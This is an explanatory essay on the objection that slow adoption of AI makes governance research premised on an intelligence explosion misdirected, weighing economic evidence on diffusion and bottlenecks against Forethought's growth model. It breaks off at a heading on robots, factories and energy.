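# The objection that slow adoption of AI makes governance research on an intelligence explosion misdirected

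## The objection and the terms it uses

AI governance researchers study how governments, companies and other institutions should handle artificial intelligence. Some of them assume that AI systems will soon do most of the work of AI research, and that progress will then be so fast that decades of change happen within a few years. The diffusion objection is that AI changes the world only as fast as people and institutions start using it regularly, that this takes a long time, and that researchers who assume such fast progress are therefore studying the wrong questions.

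When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, the model could pass the American bar exam, reportedly scoring in the top tenth of candidates. But no court was ready to rely on it. A court would first have to decide who is responsible for citations the model invents, whether the losing side may question how the model reached its result, and what happens to sealed documents after a clerk pastes them in. Some of these decisions require new rules of procedure, which courts can take years to write.

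Hospitals also worry that a tool that does well in tests may do poorly with real patients. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay about the dispute, repeats the example of a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped physicians with false alerts.

Both sides accept that an institution can take years to trust an AI system with a job it can already do. They disagree about how much can happen in the meantime.

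### Capability, deployment and diffusion

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. For example, GPT-4's bar exam score measures its capability even if no lawyer ever uses it.

Deployment means making a system available for use, either to the public or to a chosen group. With software this can take a day. Internal deployment is the use of a system inside the company that built it, often before a public release and sometimes without one. It needs a name of its own because outsiders may see nothing of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that the systems which matter most for automating AI research go to work first inside the companies, and that a good deal of automation could take place there without anyone outside knowing. (Their co-authors include senior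 staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of them are on the inside.)

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into regular, productive use, along with the changes in work, organisations and law that this requires. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell uses legal work to distinguish diffusion from invention and innovation. The next version of a language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that runs on the model is an innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

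People often treat deployment and diffusion as the same thing, and the critics think this causes a lot of confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that we learn little from the number of people with access to a system unless we also know how many of them use it, for how long, and for what. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors reported using AI. The count includes doctors who use it to transcribe dictated notes, which is very different from letting it decide on a treatment.

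The same confusion affects forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that much of the apparent disagreement about when human-level AI will arrive comes from forecasters predicting different things: a technical capability, systems in operation, or a changed society. They add that plenty of disagreement remains even when forecasters agree on what they are predicting.

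### Self-improvement, explosion and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems effectively add to the research workforce as they get better and faster at research. The larger workforce then produces still better systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

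Older technologies had feedback loops too. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, for instance, but people don't call this an explosion. On this account, AI might differ in how much of the work passes to the machines. While people still do most of the research, a better AI system speeds up only part of it. As AI takes over more of the tasks, each improvement speeds up more of the process that produces the next one.

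A loop of this kind need not accelerate, because the next advance is usually harder to find than the last. Researchers capture the balance between the two forces in a quantity *r*, the returns to research effort. Suppose that AI already does all AI research:

- If *r* < 1, the growing difficulty wins and progress fades over time.
- If *r* = 1, the two forces cancel and progress keeps its pace.
- If *r* > 1, the automated workforce grows fast enough to outrun the difficulty, and progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1.

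The calculation omits other obstacles. Experiments need computing power, models need data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training runs can take a long time. Each could be a bottleneck, a step that nobody can speed up and that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues describe it as a period when advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. The phrase comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1966 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

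This definition covers only capability. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion need not expect hospitals, armies and factories to change at the same speed, because that is a separate claim that needs its own argument. Some researchers make both claims. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI that can stand in for human researchers could lead to a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade.

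Fast takeoff here means a passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI in months or a few years. Older writers meant something much shorter. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote of "minutes, hours, or days", and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote of "weeks or less". Luuk classifies anything that takes months to years as slow. Showing that AI will not go from human-level to superhuman in a week therefore does not rule out a takeoff of eighteen months. Much of the recent governance research concerns takeoffs of this longer duration.

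### The objection in four steps

With the terms in place, the diffusion objection runs as follows.

1. AI's benefits and harms come from its use.
2. Wide use spreads slowly, however fast capability grows.
3. The governance research in question assumes that the impact of AI will be sudden.
4. So this research studies the wrong problems, and it draws effort away from better ones.

Step 1 is clearly true in one sense, since a model harms nobody if it never runs. But step 2 concerns *wide* use, so the two steps connect only if the benefits and harms that matter also come from wide use. A single company that uses a system for its own research is using it, and so is a single criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", which could mean either wide or narrow use, since a company can deploy a system to a dozen people.

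Step 2 is a claim about people and organisations, and it is supposed to hold for any level of capability. Step 3 can be checked by reading what the researchers wrote. Step 4 is a comparison, so a critic has to show that some other use of the same effort would do more good. Showing that the premise of the research is doubtful is not enough, since a country may sensibly pay a few people to plan for an earthquake that will probably not come in their lifetime.

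The critics fall into two groups. Economists who study how earlier technologies such as electricity and the computer spread tend to expect AI to spread similarly. Batabyal (2026), for example, takes up the comparison in *Artificial Intelligence*. The other group consists of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and the readers they have persuaded. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform economies and societies.

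Among the defenders, Forethought is a research organisation that wants institutions to prepare before an intelligence explosion begins, because it thinks they will be too slow once it has begun. The AI Futures Project is a Californian research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) summarises the scenario as one in which AI agents outdo people at virtually every task within two years.

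### Three versions

People who raise the objection may be making any of three claims, which depend on different steps.

**Capability will not explode.** In this version, the loop of self-improvement never starts, or it stalls against one of the bottlenecks. Taken alone, this claim has little to do with diffusion, because if there is no explosion, the premise of the research is false however quickly AI is adopted. A critic can therefore skip steps 1 and 2 and reach step 4 from step 3 alone, which says that the research rests on sudden change.

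Slow diffusion could still slow capability growth if developers can improve AI only by learning from its use in the world, because each round of progress would have to wait for the previous round to spread. *Lab vs. Life* draws this argument out of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The essay contrasts AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and passed the best human players after three hours of training. Waymo's cars have a development history of some twenty years, because developers had to prove every stage on real streets. Defenders think AI research is closer to chess than to driving. Chan and colleagues describe it as mainly digital work with many clear measures of success, in which an AI agent can make a change, test it and immediately see whether it helped. They deny the added premise that capability will not explode, or at least deny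 that anyone knows it to be true.

**Capability may explode, but its impact will still be slow.** This is the diffusion objection proper, and whether it succeeds depends on steps 1 and 2. Narayanan and Kapoor say their forecast of slow change does not depend on AI progress stalling. They write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough tomorrow should change whether people accept their view. Many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the system, in regulation, work habits and organisations that need years to rearrange themselves, and an AI that improves its own design does not remove them. Capability still matters a little to their position, even on this version, because they grant in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives.

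Luuk reaches a similar conclusion from the time that experiments take. Luuk argues that a more intelligent system picks better experiments, but each one takes as long as before, so new physical technology cannot arrive as fast as the system can think. Luuk would have governance restrict what AI systems can do and what they can find out, and focus less on how intelligent they are. Luuk notes that the argument does not apply to purely digital domains, where tests take almost no time, or to cases where a catastrophic device already exists and only weak authorisation controls prevent its use.

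Defenders mostly dispute step 1 of this version. They deny that harm and benefit require wide use, since a capability held by a few actors may be enough. Some also question step 2, arguing that AI could adapt itself to an existing job, whereas earlier technologies made people rebuild the job around the machine. In answer to step 3, Forethought's researchers do not assume that society will speed up along with the technology. They expect human decisions and institutional timetables to stay about as slow as they are, so they want preparation to start early. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They still want preparation because they consider the chance of severe effects large enough to justify it. A researcher can therefore agree with much of step 2 and still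 reject step 4.

**Acting on the premise does harm if the premise is false.** This version of the objection needs only a fair chance, not a confident forecast, that AI will turn out to be an ordinary technology, along with policies that would be harmful in that case. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if no such thing is coming. They mainly mean nonproliferation, a policy of limiting who can build or obtain dangerous AI capabilities. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defences and its capacity to recover from harm, whatever the source. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint.

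The objection depends mainly on step 4 and on a link that the four steps leave out, from research to policy. Studying what might happen in an intelligence explosion does not itself restrict anyone's access to AI. It does damage only if it leads someone to adopt a damaging policy, or if it uses money and talent that other work needed. Defenders deny that the research leads so readily to damaging policy. Chan and colleagues first ask policymakers to seek better information about how far AI companies have automated their research, and they warn that a badly drafted law could let a government slow down every company except a favourite. Forethought's proposals include continued access to frontier AI for many parties, which is close to the opposite of what the critics fear. Other proposals from defenders are more restrictive. Chan and colleagues would also have governments consider limits on how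 much capabilities may rise within a given period, and options to pause particular research workloads in data centres. A critic who doubts the premise has more reason to object to these proposals, since such limits delay useful systems as well as dangerous ones.

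## Before 2025: what economists had found about slow adoption and bottlenecks

Step 2 of the diffusion objection, that wide adoption is slow, rests on economic history that long predates chatbots. Economists who studied electricity and computers found long delays between an invention and its effect on output. Economists later studied bottlenecks, meaning how much automation can add to output while people still have to do some of the tasks. Unlike a delay, which eventually ends, a bottleneck limits AI until somebody finds a way round it.

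### Electric motors in factories built for steam

Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. Seventeen years later, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light. The motors' share of factory power reached half around 1920. These figures come from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by the economic historian Paul David, who wanted to explain why measured productivity growth in his own time had faded just as a wave of inventions in microelectronics, lasers and new materials arrived.

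In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft near the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners had to place machines close to the shaft, often on several floors of a heavy building, and when the shaft stopped, a whole department stopped. The first owners to electrify mostly kept this arrangement and used electric motors to turn the old shafts, which saved some fuel but had few other benefits.

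The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Factories could then be light, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work, and a foreman could shut down one part for repairs while the rest kept running. But this usually required a new building, and owners had little reason to replace one that still worked. Electricity also stayed expensive until about the First World War. Productivity in American manufacturing picked up only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, and David calculated that the growth of electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the improvement.

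So the delay came mainly from the cost of replacing buildings and reorganising work, and better motors alone would not have removed it. Critics of fast AI timelines expect hospitals and law firms to face similar costs. Some defenders think AI could fit into existing jobs, which would avoid much of the rebuilding.

In a longer working paper, David (1989) warned that the analogy between information technology and electricity would have many limitations if anyone took it very literally. In the abstract of another version, *Computer and Dynamo*, he also stressed that such transitions are contingent and path-dependent. The forty-year delay occurred with one technology in one country, so it shows that a useful invention can take decades to pay off, but it doesn't predict how long the next one will take.

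### The productivity paradox and the J-curve

David's puzzle is known as Solow's productivity paradox. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by roughly 1.5 per cent a year between 1973 and 1995, about half its earlier pace, even though firms were buying computers throughout. It then grew by nearly 3 per cent a year until about 2004. David's advice to be patient seemed right during that decade, but growth then slowed again.

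Part of the paradox may lie in the statistics, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a company spends a million dollars on retraining its staff and reorganising its records so that it can use new software. National accountants mostly treat the million as a running cost. They record more spending but no more output, so measured productivity falls, even though the company has built a valuable asset. Some years later the asset raises the company's output. Because the accountants never recorded the asset, measured productivity then rises faster than actual productivity. On a graph, the fall and later rise form a J.

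Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated the hidden investment partly from how the stock market valued companies with a lot of research spending, software and hardware. After correcting for investment linked to computers and software, they estimated that the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure.

This weakens one popular argument against AI, that a technology with no visible effect on productivity is having no effect. But it doesn't show that a payoff is coming, because a company that wastes its million dollars on useless retraining looks much the same in the official figures for the first few years as one that is building a hidden asset. Building that asset also takes time, so the J-curve is compatible with slow diffusion.

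### How long countries take to adopt a technology

Electricity and computers are only two cases. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. They estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. They also found that countries had adopted newer technologies faster than older ones, and that differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries.

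The lag has therefore shortened, but it measures when a technology arrives in a country, which is only part of diffusion as defined here. Comin and Martí Mestieri separated arrival from intensity of use in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018). They found that over the past two centuries, poor countries had closed much of the gap with rich countries in arrival times but had fallen further behind in how heavily they used the technologies.

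It is a mistake to apply the 45-year average to AI, because a chatbot can reach most countries within days of its release. But release doesn't mean the chatbot has diffused, since countries did not converge in how intensively they used earlier technologies. The average also covers rich and poor countries alike, while people who worry about an intelligence explosion are mostly thinking about a few companies in one or two rich ones. How long the average country took to adopt a technology is little evidence of what its first users could do with it.

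### The bottleneck model

Even if adoption were instant, with machines taking over every task as soon as they could do it, output might still rise only modestly because of the tasks machines still couldn't do. The best-known model of this comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which Aghion, Jones and Jones first circulated in 2017. It builds on the economist William Baumol's observation that as farms and factories became more productive, their products became cheap and their share of the economy shrank, while services that nobody could speed up took a growing share. Growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

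In the model, the economy's output *Y* combines the outputs of many tasks. Leaving out changes over time, the production function is

Y = A · (∫ Xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

where Xᵢ is the amount of task *i* that workers or machines perform, the integral adds up all tasks from 0 to 1, and *A* stands for the general level of technology. The number ρ determines how easily one task can stand in for another. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ) and stays constant throughout, hence the name "constant-elasticity" function.

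The elasticity measures how much people change their relative use of tasks when relative prices change. If it is 0.5, a 1 per cent fall in a task's relative price raises its relative use by about half a per cent. Whenever the elasticity is below 1, the extra use doesn't make up for the lower price, so the task's share of spending falls. A restaurant that gets its ingredients free will serve more meals, but only as many as its cooks can prepare.

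For example, if the elasticity is 0.5, ρ equals −1. If all tasks also count equally and *A* is 1, output is 1 divided by the average of 1/X across the tasks. Workers start out spread evenly, with X = 1 in every task, so output is 1.

If machines make half the tasks free, X grows without limit in those tasks and 1/X falls to zero. In the other tasks, 1/X is still 1. The average of 1/X is therefore one half, so output only doubles, from 1 to 2.

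That assumes the workers whose tasks disappeared do nothing else. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, so X = 2 and 1/X = 0.5. The average of 1/X over all tasks is now 0.25, so output is 4.

In general, if machines take over a share *s* of the tasks, the ceiling is 1/(1 − s) when the other workers stay where they are and 1/(1 − s)² when the freed workers move. The ceilings rise steeply near the end:

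| Share of tasks that become free | Ceiling on output, labour fixed | Ceiling on output, freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

If half of all tasks resist automation, bottlenecks are a strong argument against explosive growth. But the same argument allows an economy 20 or even 400 times as large once 95 per cent of tasks are automated, which is far from normal. The strength of the argument therefore depends mostly on the share of tasks left unautomated, which the model cannot predict.

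The ceiling on output also depends on the elasticity. At 0.8 instead of 0.5, automating half the tasks allows output to rise 16-fold with labour fixed and 32-fold if the workers move to the remaining tasks. At 1 there is no ceiling. An economy approaches these limits only as machine output in the automated tasks becomes enormous, and the figures don't indicate how long that would take.

Aghion and colleagues show that automation can go very far without causing explosive growth. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so the share left to people shrinks towards zero. Growth still settles at a steady rate, and labour ends up with about two thirds of income, because the few tasks people still do are scarce and everyone needs them. Growth statistics in that economy would look ordinary even as machines took over one job after another.

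**When the tasks are research.** The economists then apply the same function to the production of ideas, which is where it meets the intelligence explosion. Their results depend on how much of the research the machines do:

- If machines take over some research tasks once and then stop, ideas come faster for a while. In the usual case, where new ideas get harder to find, long-run growth returns to its old rate.
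- If machines keep taking over a constant fraction of what remains, a fixed number of researchers concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. Growth is then permanently faster, but it does not explode.
- If machines take over every research task, and past discoveries make new ones easier, growth accelerates until the equations give infinite income at a finite date.

Infinite income is a sign that the equations have left something out, such as land or energy. The important result is the large difference between the second and third cases, since the only change is that machines take over the last few tasks. With an elasticity of 1, income can become infinite even if machines don't do every task. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which automating half the tasks in both production and research is enough, provided that new ideas raise output strongly.

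The model that critics often cite against an intelligence explosion also predicts one under certain conditions. Those conditions concern facts about AI laboratories, namely whether AI research still includes a task that people must do and how much the rest of the work depends on it.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding doubts that there would be an explosion. Even with a million times as many agents writing software, Vinding argues, hardware production and energy would soon become the next bottlenecks, and loosening those would require improving the whole economy. Most engines and power plants also already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the efficiency that physics allows, Vinding adds, so their efficiency can double a couple more times at most. These limits are a good reason to doubt that thinking alone could produce an industrial explosion, but a weaker reason to doubt that better software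 could make AI more capable on chips that companies already own.

### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise American total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.07 per cent a year. Total factor productivity is the output that a given amount of labour and capital can produce.

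The calculation is short. By a standard result in economics, the gain in productivity is roughly the share of the economy's tasks that become cheaper, multiplied by the average saving in those tasks. Acemoglu took the inputs from other people's research:

1. About 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, are ones that AI could do or help with.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 per cent of those within ten years, a figure from a study of computer vision. That leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks.
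3. Experiments with AI tools suggested an average saving of 27 per cent on labour, which is about 14.4 per cent of total costs once other expenses count as well.
4. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives 0.66 per cent.

He then lowered the figure to below 0.53 per cent, because the experiments covered easy tasks, such as routine writing, where it is clear what a good result looks like. He expected smaller savings on tasks where the right answer depends on context, such as diagnosing a patient with several illnesses.

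The main criticism is that the calculation holds AI roughly at its 2023 level and counts only savings in existing tasks, leaving out new products, new kinds of work and faster science. Acemoglu said he did not expect AI to transform science within the ten years his estimate covered. That may be reasonable, but because he assumed there would be no intelligence explosion, his estimate cannot serve as evidence against one.

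Acemoglu's inputs are also open to dispute, even if one accepts his method. Philippe Aghion, one of the economists behind the bottleneck model, and Simon Bunel repeated the exercise in *AI and Growth* (2024) with other published figures. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's, and their range ran from 0.07 to 1.24. Depending on the inputs, the same calculation can thus give a barely noticeable effect or one comparable to the computer boom of the late 1990s. Neither version could produce a century of progress in a decade, because both leave out the automation of research.

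### Ding on diffusion and national power

Governments often care less about the size of the gain than about who gets it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that over the long run, the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy gains more than the country that invents it. He disputes the assumption, found in much writing on AI and international rivalry, that the country with the first or best systems will dominate.

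He compares this with an older theory that a country rises by dominating a few new and fast-growing industries. On that theory, Germany should have had the advantage in the late nineteenth century, because its chemical industry led the world. But the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits its ability to spread better machine tools and standardised production across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the second half of the twentieth century, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and in important kinds of computer chip, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding thinks this is because firms learned to use computers in many more industries in the United States than in Japan.

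On this view, a government should train many people to apply AI competently, connect universities with ordinary firms, and worry less about whether a rival has built the most advanced model.

Ding's history is good evidence for step 2 of the objection. It also supports part of step 4, because it identifies a better use of public effort if the aim is long-run economic strength. It is less clear how far the history applies to other aims. Ding uses a small number of cases to explain which countries came to lead the world economy over several decades, and none of those cases involved a technology that took over the work of improving itself. He did not intend his theory to guide a government's response to a system that a few people could use to cause a disaster next year.

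### Thorstad and the charge that the premise moved money

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is an early version of the complaint that belief in an intelligence explosion has misdirected resources. Thorstad doubts that capability will explode at all and does not use the diffusion argument, so his paper is an example of the first of the three versions set out above.

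Thorstad attacks a strong hypothesis, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He notes that its defenders usually assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In a model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that also assumed hyperbolic growth and projected an infinite human population by 2026.

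He thinks such claims need very strong evidence, and that the available evidence points the other way. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

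The returns to research effort, *r*, can be above 1 even while each advance is harder to find than the last, so falling research productivity does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Thorstad is right that a high *r* today need not stay high through many rounds of improvement, and that defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis have to argue that it will.

Thorstad's bottleneck argument draws on Aghion and colleagues. He points out that if nine tenths of the steps in a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. The middle column of the table above uses the same arithmetic. This limit is a serious problem for Bostrom's eighteen months to infinity. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of AI research into one, and Chan and colleagues would count that as an intelligence explosion for as long as it lasted. Thorstad's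 argument is therefore a much stronger objection to the hypothesis he chose than to the more modest one behind recent governance research.

*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to philosophical critics by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author, similarly separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. The paper, written for an academic journal and circulated for comment before publication, argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. It also offers a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

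One reader objected that the model treats a thousand copies of an AI researcher like a thousand different people. The reader wrote that copies share the same blind spots and that science advances through disagreement. One author answered that copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, and that a company hiring real people soon runs out of the best ones. Neither had data on how research teams made of copies perform. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, another response to the philosophical critics, concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but still considers rapid changes that matter for safety credible.

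Thorstad writes that the singularity hypothesis helped to move donations from global health and development to preventing catastrophes such as one caused by self-improving AI. He says this happened through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give. In his working paper, Thorstad (2022) called it a "large shift", but the published version drops the word "large". He gives no figures in either version and does not separate donors who were moved by the hypothesis from those who had other reasons to worry about AI. He also acknowledges that some recent arguments for catastrophic risk do not rely on the hypothesis.

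In an interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad said he wanted people to spend more time and money on pressing problems that affect the world today. Vinding had similarly argued, in a critique of an essay urging altruists to prioritise AI, that its supporters had not thought carefully enough about what else they could do with the same effort.

Thorstad's best argument for spending less now is that if powerful AI is far away, safety methods designed for today's systems may be useless for the systems that eventually arrive, much as methods for older rule-based programs would be of little use for modern neural networks. Later generations will also know more and probably have more money. These are real reasons to wait, even for someone who takes the danger seriously, but they lose most of their force if powerful AI could arrive within a few years.

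## March and April 2025: research agendas built on an intelligence explosion

In spring 2025, two groups of researchers argued that powerful AI may well be only a few years away, which, if true, would undercut Thorstad's case for waiting. On 11 March, Forethought published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse. On 3 April, the AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027*.

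MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three explosions, each of which helps to cause the next. In the intelligence explosion, AI systems come to do far more research than people. In the technology explosion, this research produces new inventions much faster. In the industrial explosion, robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the technology explosion alone would cause most of the problems they want people to prepare for, so their case depends mainly on the claim that more research would speed up technology.

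### How fast AI research effort grows

The quantity they track is "AI research effort", the number of human researchers working remotely who would be needed to match what all AI systems contribute. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate its growth from two trends:

- The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04.
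- The computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year.

Multiplying the two gives 25, so each year companies could run 25 times as many copies of an equally capable AI researcher as the year before. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes AI research effort as growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort, because a 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for human effort. Measured in doublings, AI effort grows roughly 80 times faster, since it doubles between four and five times a year and human effort doubles about once every 18 years. That is still an enormous difference, but it matters only once AI can do what human researchers do, because adding more copies of an AI won't supply a research skill that every copy lacks.

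The argument therefore starts from "parity", the point at which AI contributes as much to research as people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and could come within a few years. They point out that in about eighteen months, AI systems went from doing little better than guessing on a test of hard science questions to beating experts with doctorates. They acknowledge that test questions are tidier than real research, in which people must choose a direction and often wait days for an experiment to finish.

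They then project the decade after parity in two scenarios, shown here as growth per year:

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over the decade | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

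The aggressive scenario includes a software feedback loop, in which AI systems keep finding better algorithms for AI without needing more chips. The paper gives such a loop roughly even odds of accelerating progress. The conservative scenario has no loop, and training runs have stopped growing because companies can't get enough power for larger ones. If a century of progress in a decade follows even from this scenario, a critic cannot refute the argument just by denying recursive self-improvement.

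The conservative scenario still requires new chips and power stations, because the computing power for running AI grows a thousandfold over the decade. It also assumes that algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year after training runs stop growing. Elsewhere, the paper projects algorithmic gains by assuming that they keep pace with the growth of training runs, so it is unclear why the gains would continue once that growth stops.

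### From research effort to a century in a decade

To work out how much extra research a century of progress would take, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At the paper's value of 0.75, ten times as many researchers make progress only about 5.6 times as fast. The exponent β, for which the paper uses 2.4, accounts for new ideas getting harder to find. Both values come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on falling research productivity.

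When research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology in this model settles at a growth rate of 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. A "century of progress" is what a hundred years at that rate would bring, which is technology about three and a half times as productive as today's. Fitting it into ten years takes three steps:

1. Technology has to start growing ten times as fast. Research effort must therefore jump about 21.5-fold at once, because 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is 10.
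2. Ideas now get harder to find ten times as fast too. To keep up, research effort has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade.
3. Together, 21.5 × 29 comes to roughly 620.

So the world would need about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, and the conservative scenario provides ten million times as much. By the paper's calculation, technology would end up about 50 times as productive, equal to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Solving the paper's equation directly gives lower figures, about 33 times and 280 years, but these are still far more than its argument needs.

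### Experiments and laboratories

Up to this point the only input is thinking. Research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to handle them, and these would not multiply just because AI systems did. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, and in a footnote they split research effort into thinking, *C*, and physical inputs, *P*:

S = C^0.7 · P^0.3

They chose 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of American spending on research and development. If physical inputs never grow at all, the 620-fold requirement rises to about 7,400-fold, and the authors allow for 10,000. The conservative scenario exceeds even that a thousand times over. (In the main text they give the conservative growth as ten billion-fold, which would make the margin a million, but their own table supports only ten million.)

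The equation gives these amounts of progress in a decade, in years at the ordinary rate, if research effort starts from today's level:

| Yearly growth in AI research effort | Thinking is the only input | Physical inputs stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 25-fold (aggressive scenario) | 660 | 430 |
| 5-fold (conservative scenario) | 280 | 170 |
| 2.5-fold (conservative, with no new computing power) | 125 | 70 |

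The model still produces a century's worth of progress without a software feedback loop. It also does so if computing power stops growing altogether, provided that thinking is the only input, but it produces less than that if progress also depends on laboratories and they don't grow either.

The paper's results depend more on how it combines thinking with physical inputs than on any number in the table. Its formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, the value at which the economists' bottleneck model has no ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking could raise research effort only 3.3-fold if the laboratories stayed the same. The decade would then produce about 18 years of progress, compared with 170 in the conservative scenario. The paper assumes the value of 1 and doesn't estimate it, so its calculation cannot settle a disagreement with someone who thinks laboratories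 are a bottleneck.

Another footnote, credited to Phil Trammell, concerns experiments that have to wait for the results of earlier ones. As AI researchers multiply, they may run out of work they can do in parallel. If each tenfold rise in research effort therefore adds only a fixed amount to the speed of progress, ten million times the effort makes technology advance about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. On this assumption, according to the footnote, the case "no longer seems clear".

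*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* still considers a century of progress in a decade more likely than not, partly because overall progress is an average across fields. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance very quickly while medicine and particle physics did not advance at all. This may be true, but it changes what a century of progress means. The paper's own list of what the last century produced includes penicillin, jet aircraft, nuclear power and high-yield crops, all of which people had to test and build. A decade of great progress in mathematics with no new medicines would be much less disruptive.

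Their better reason is that AI could get far more out of each experiment. If laboratory time is scarce and thinking is plentiful, it makes sense to devote the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the best experiment and analysing the data. AI researchers could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and combine expertise from many fields. With so much to gain, investors would pay for more laboratories. These changes would weaken the bottleneck, although nobody knows by how much. In drug research, for instance, better planning could spare a company dozens of failed trials, but it would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

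### Robots, factories and energy

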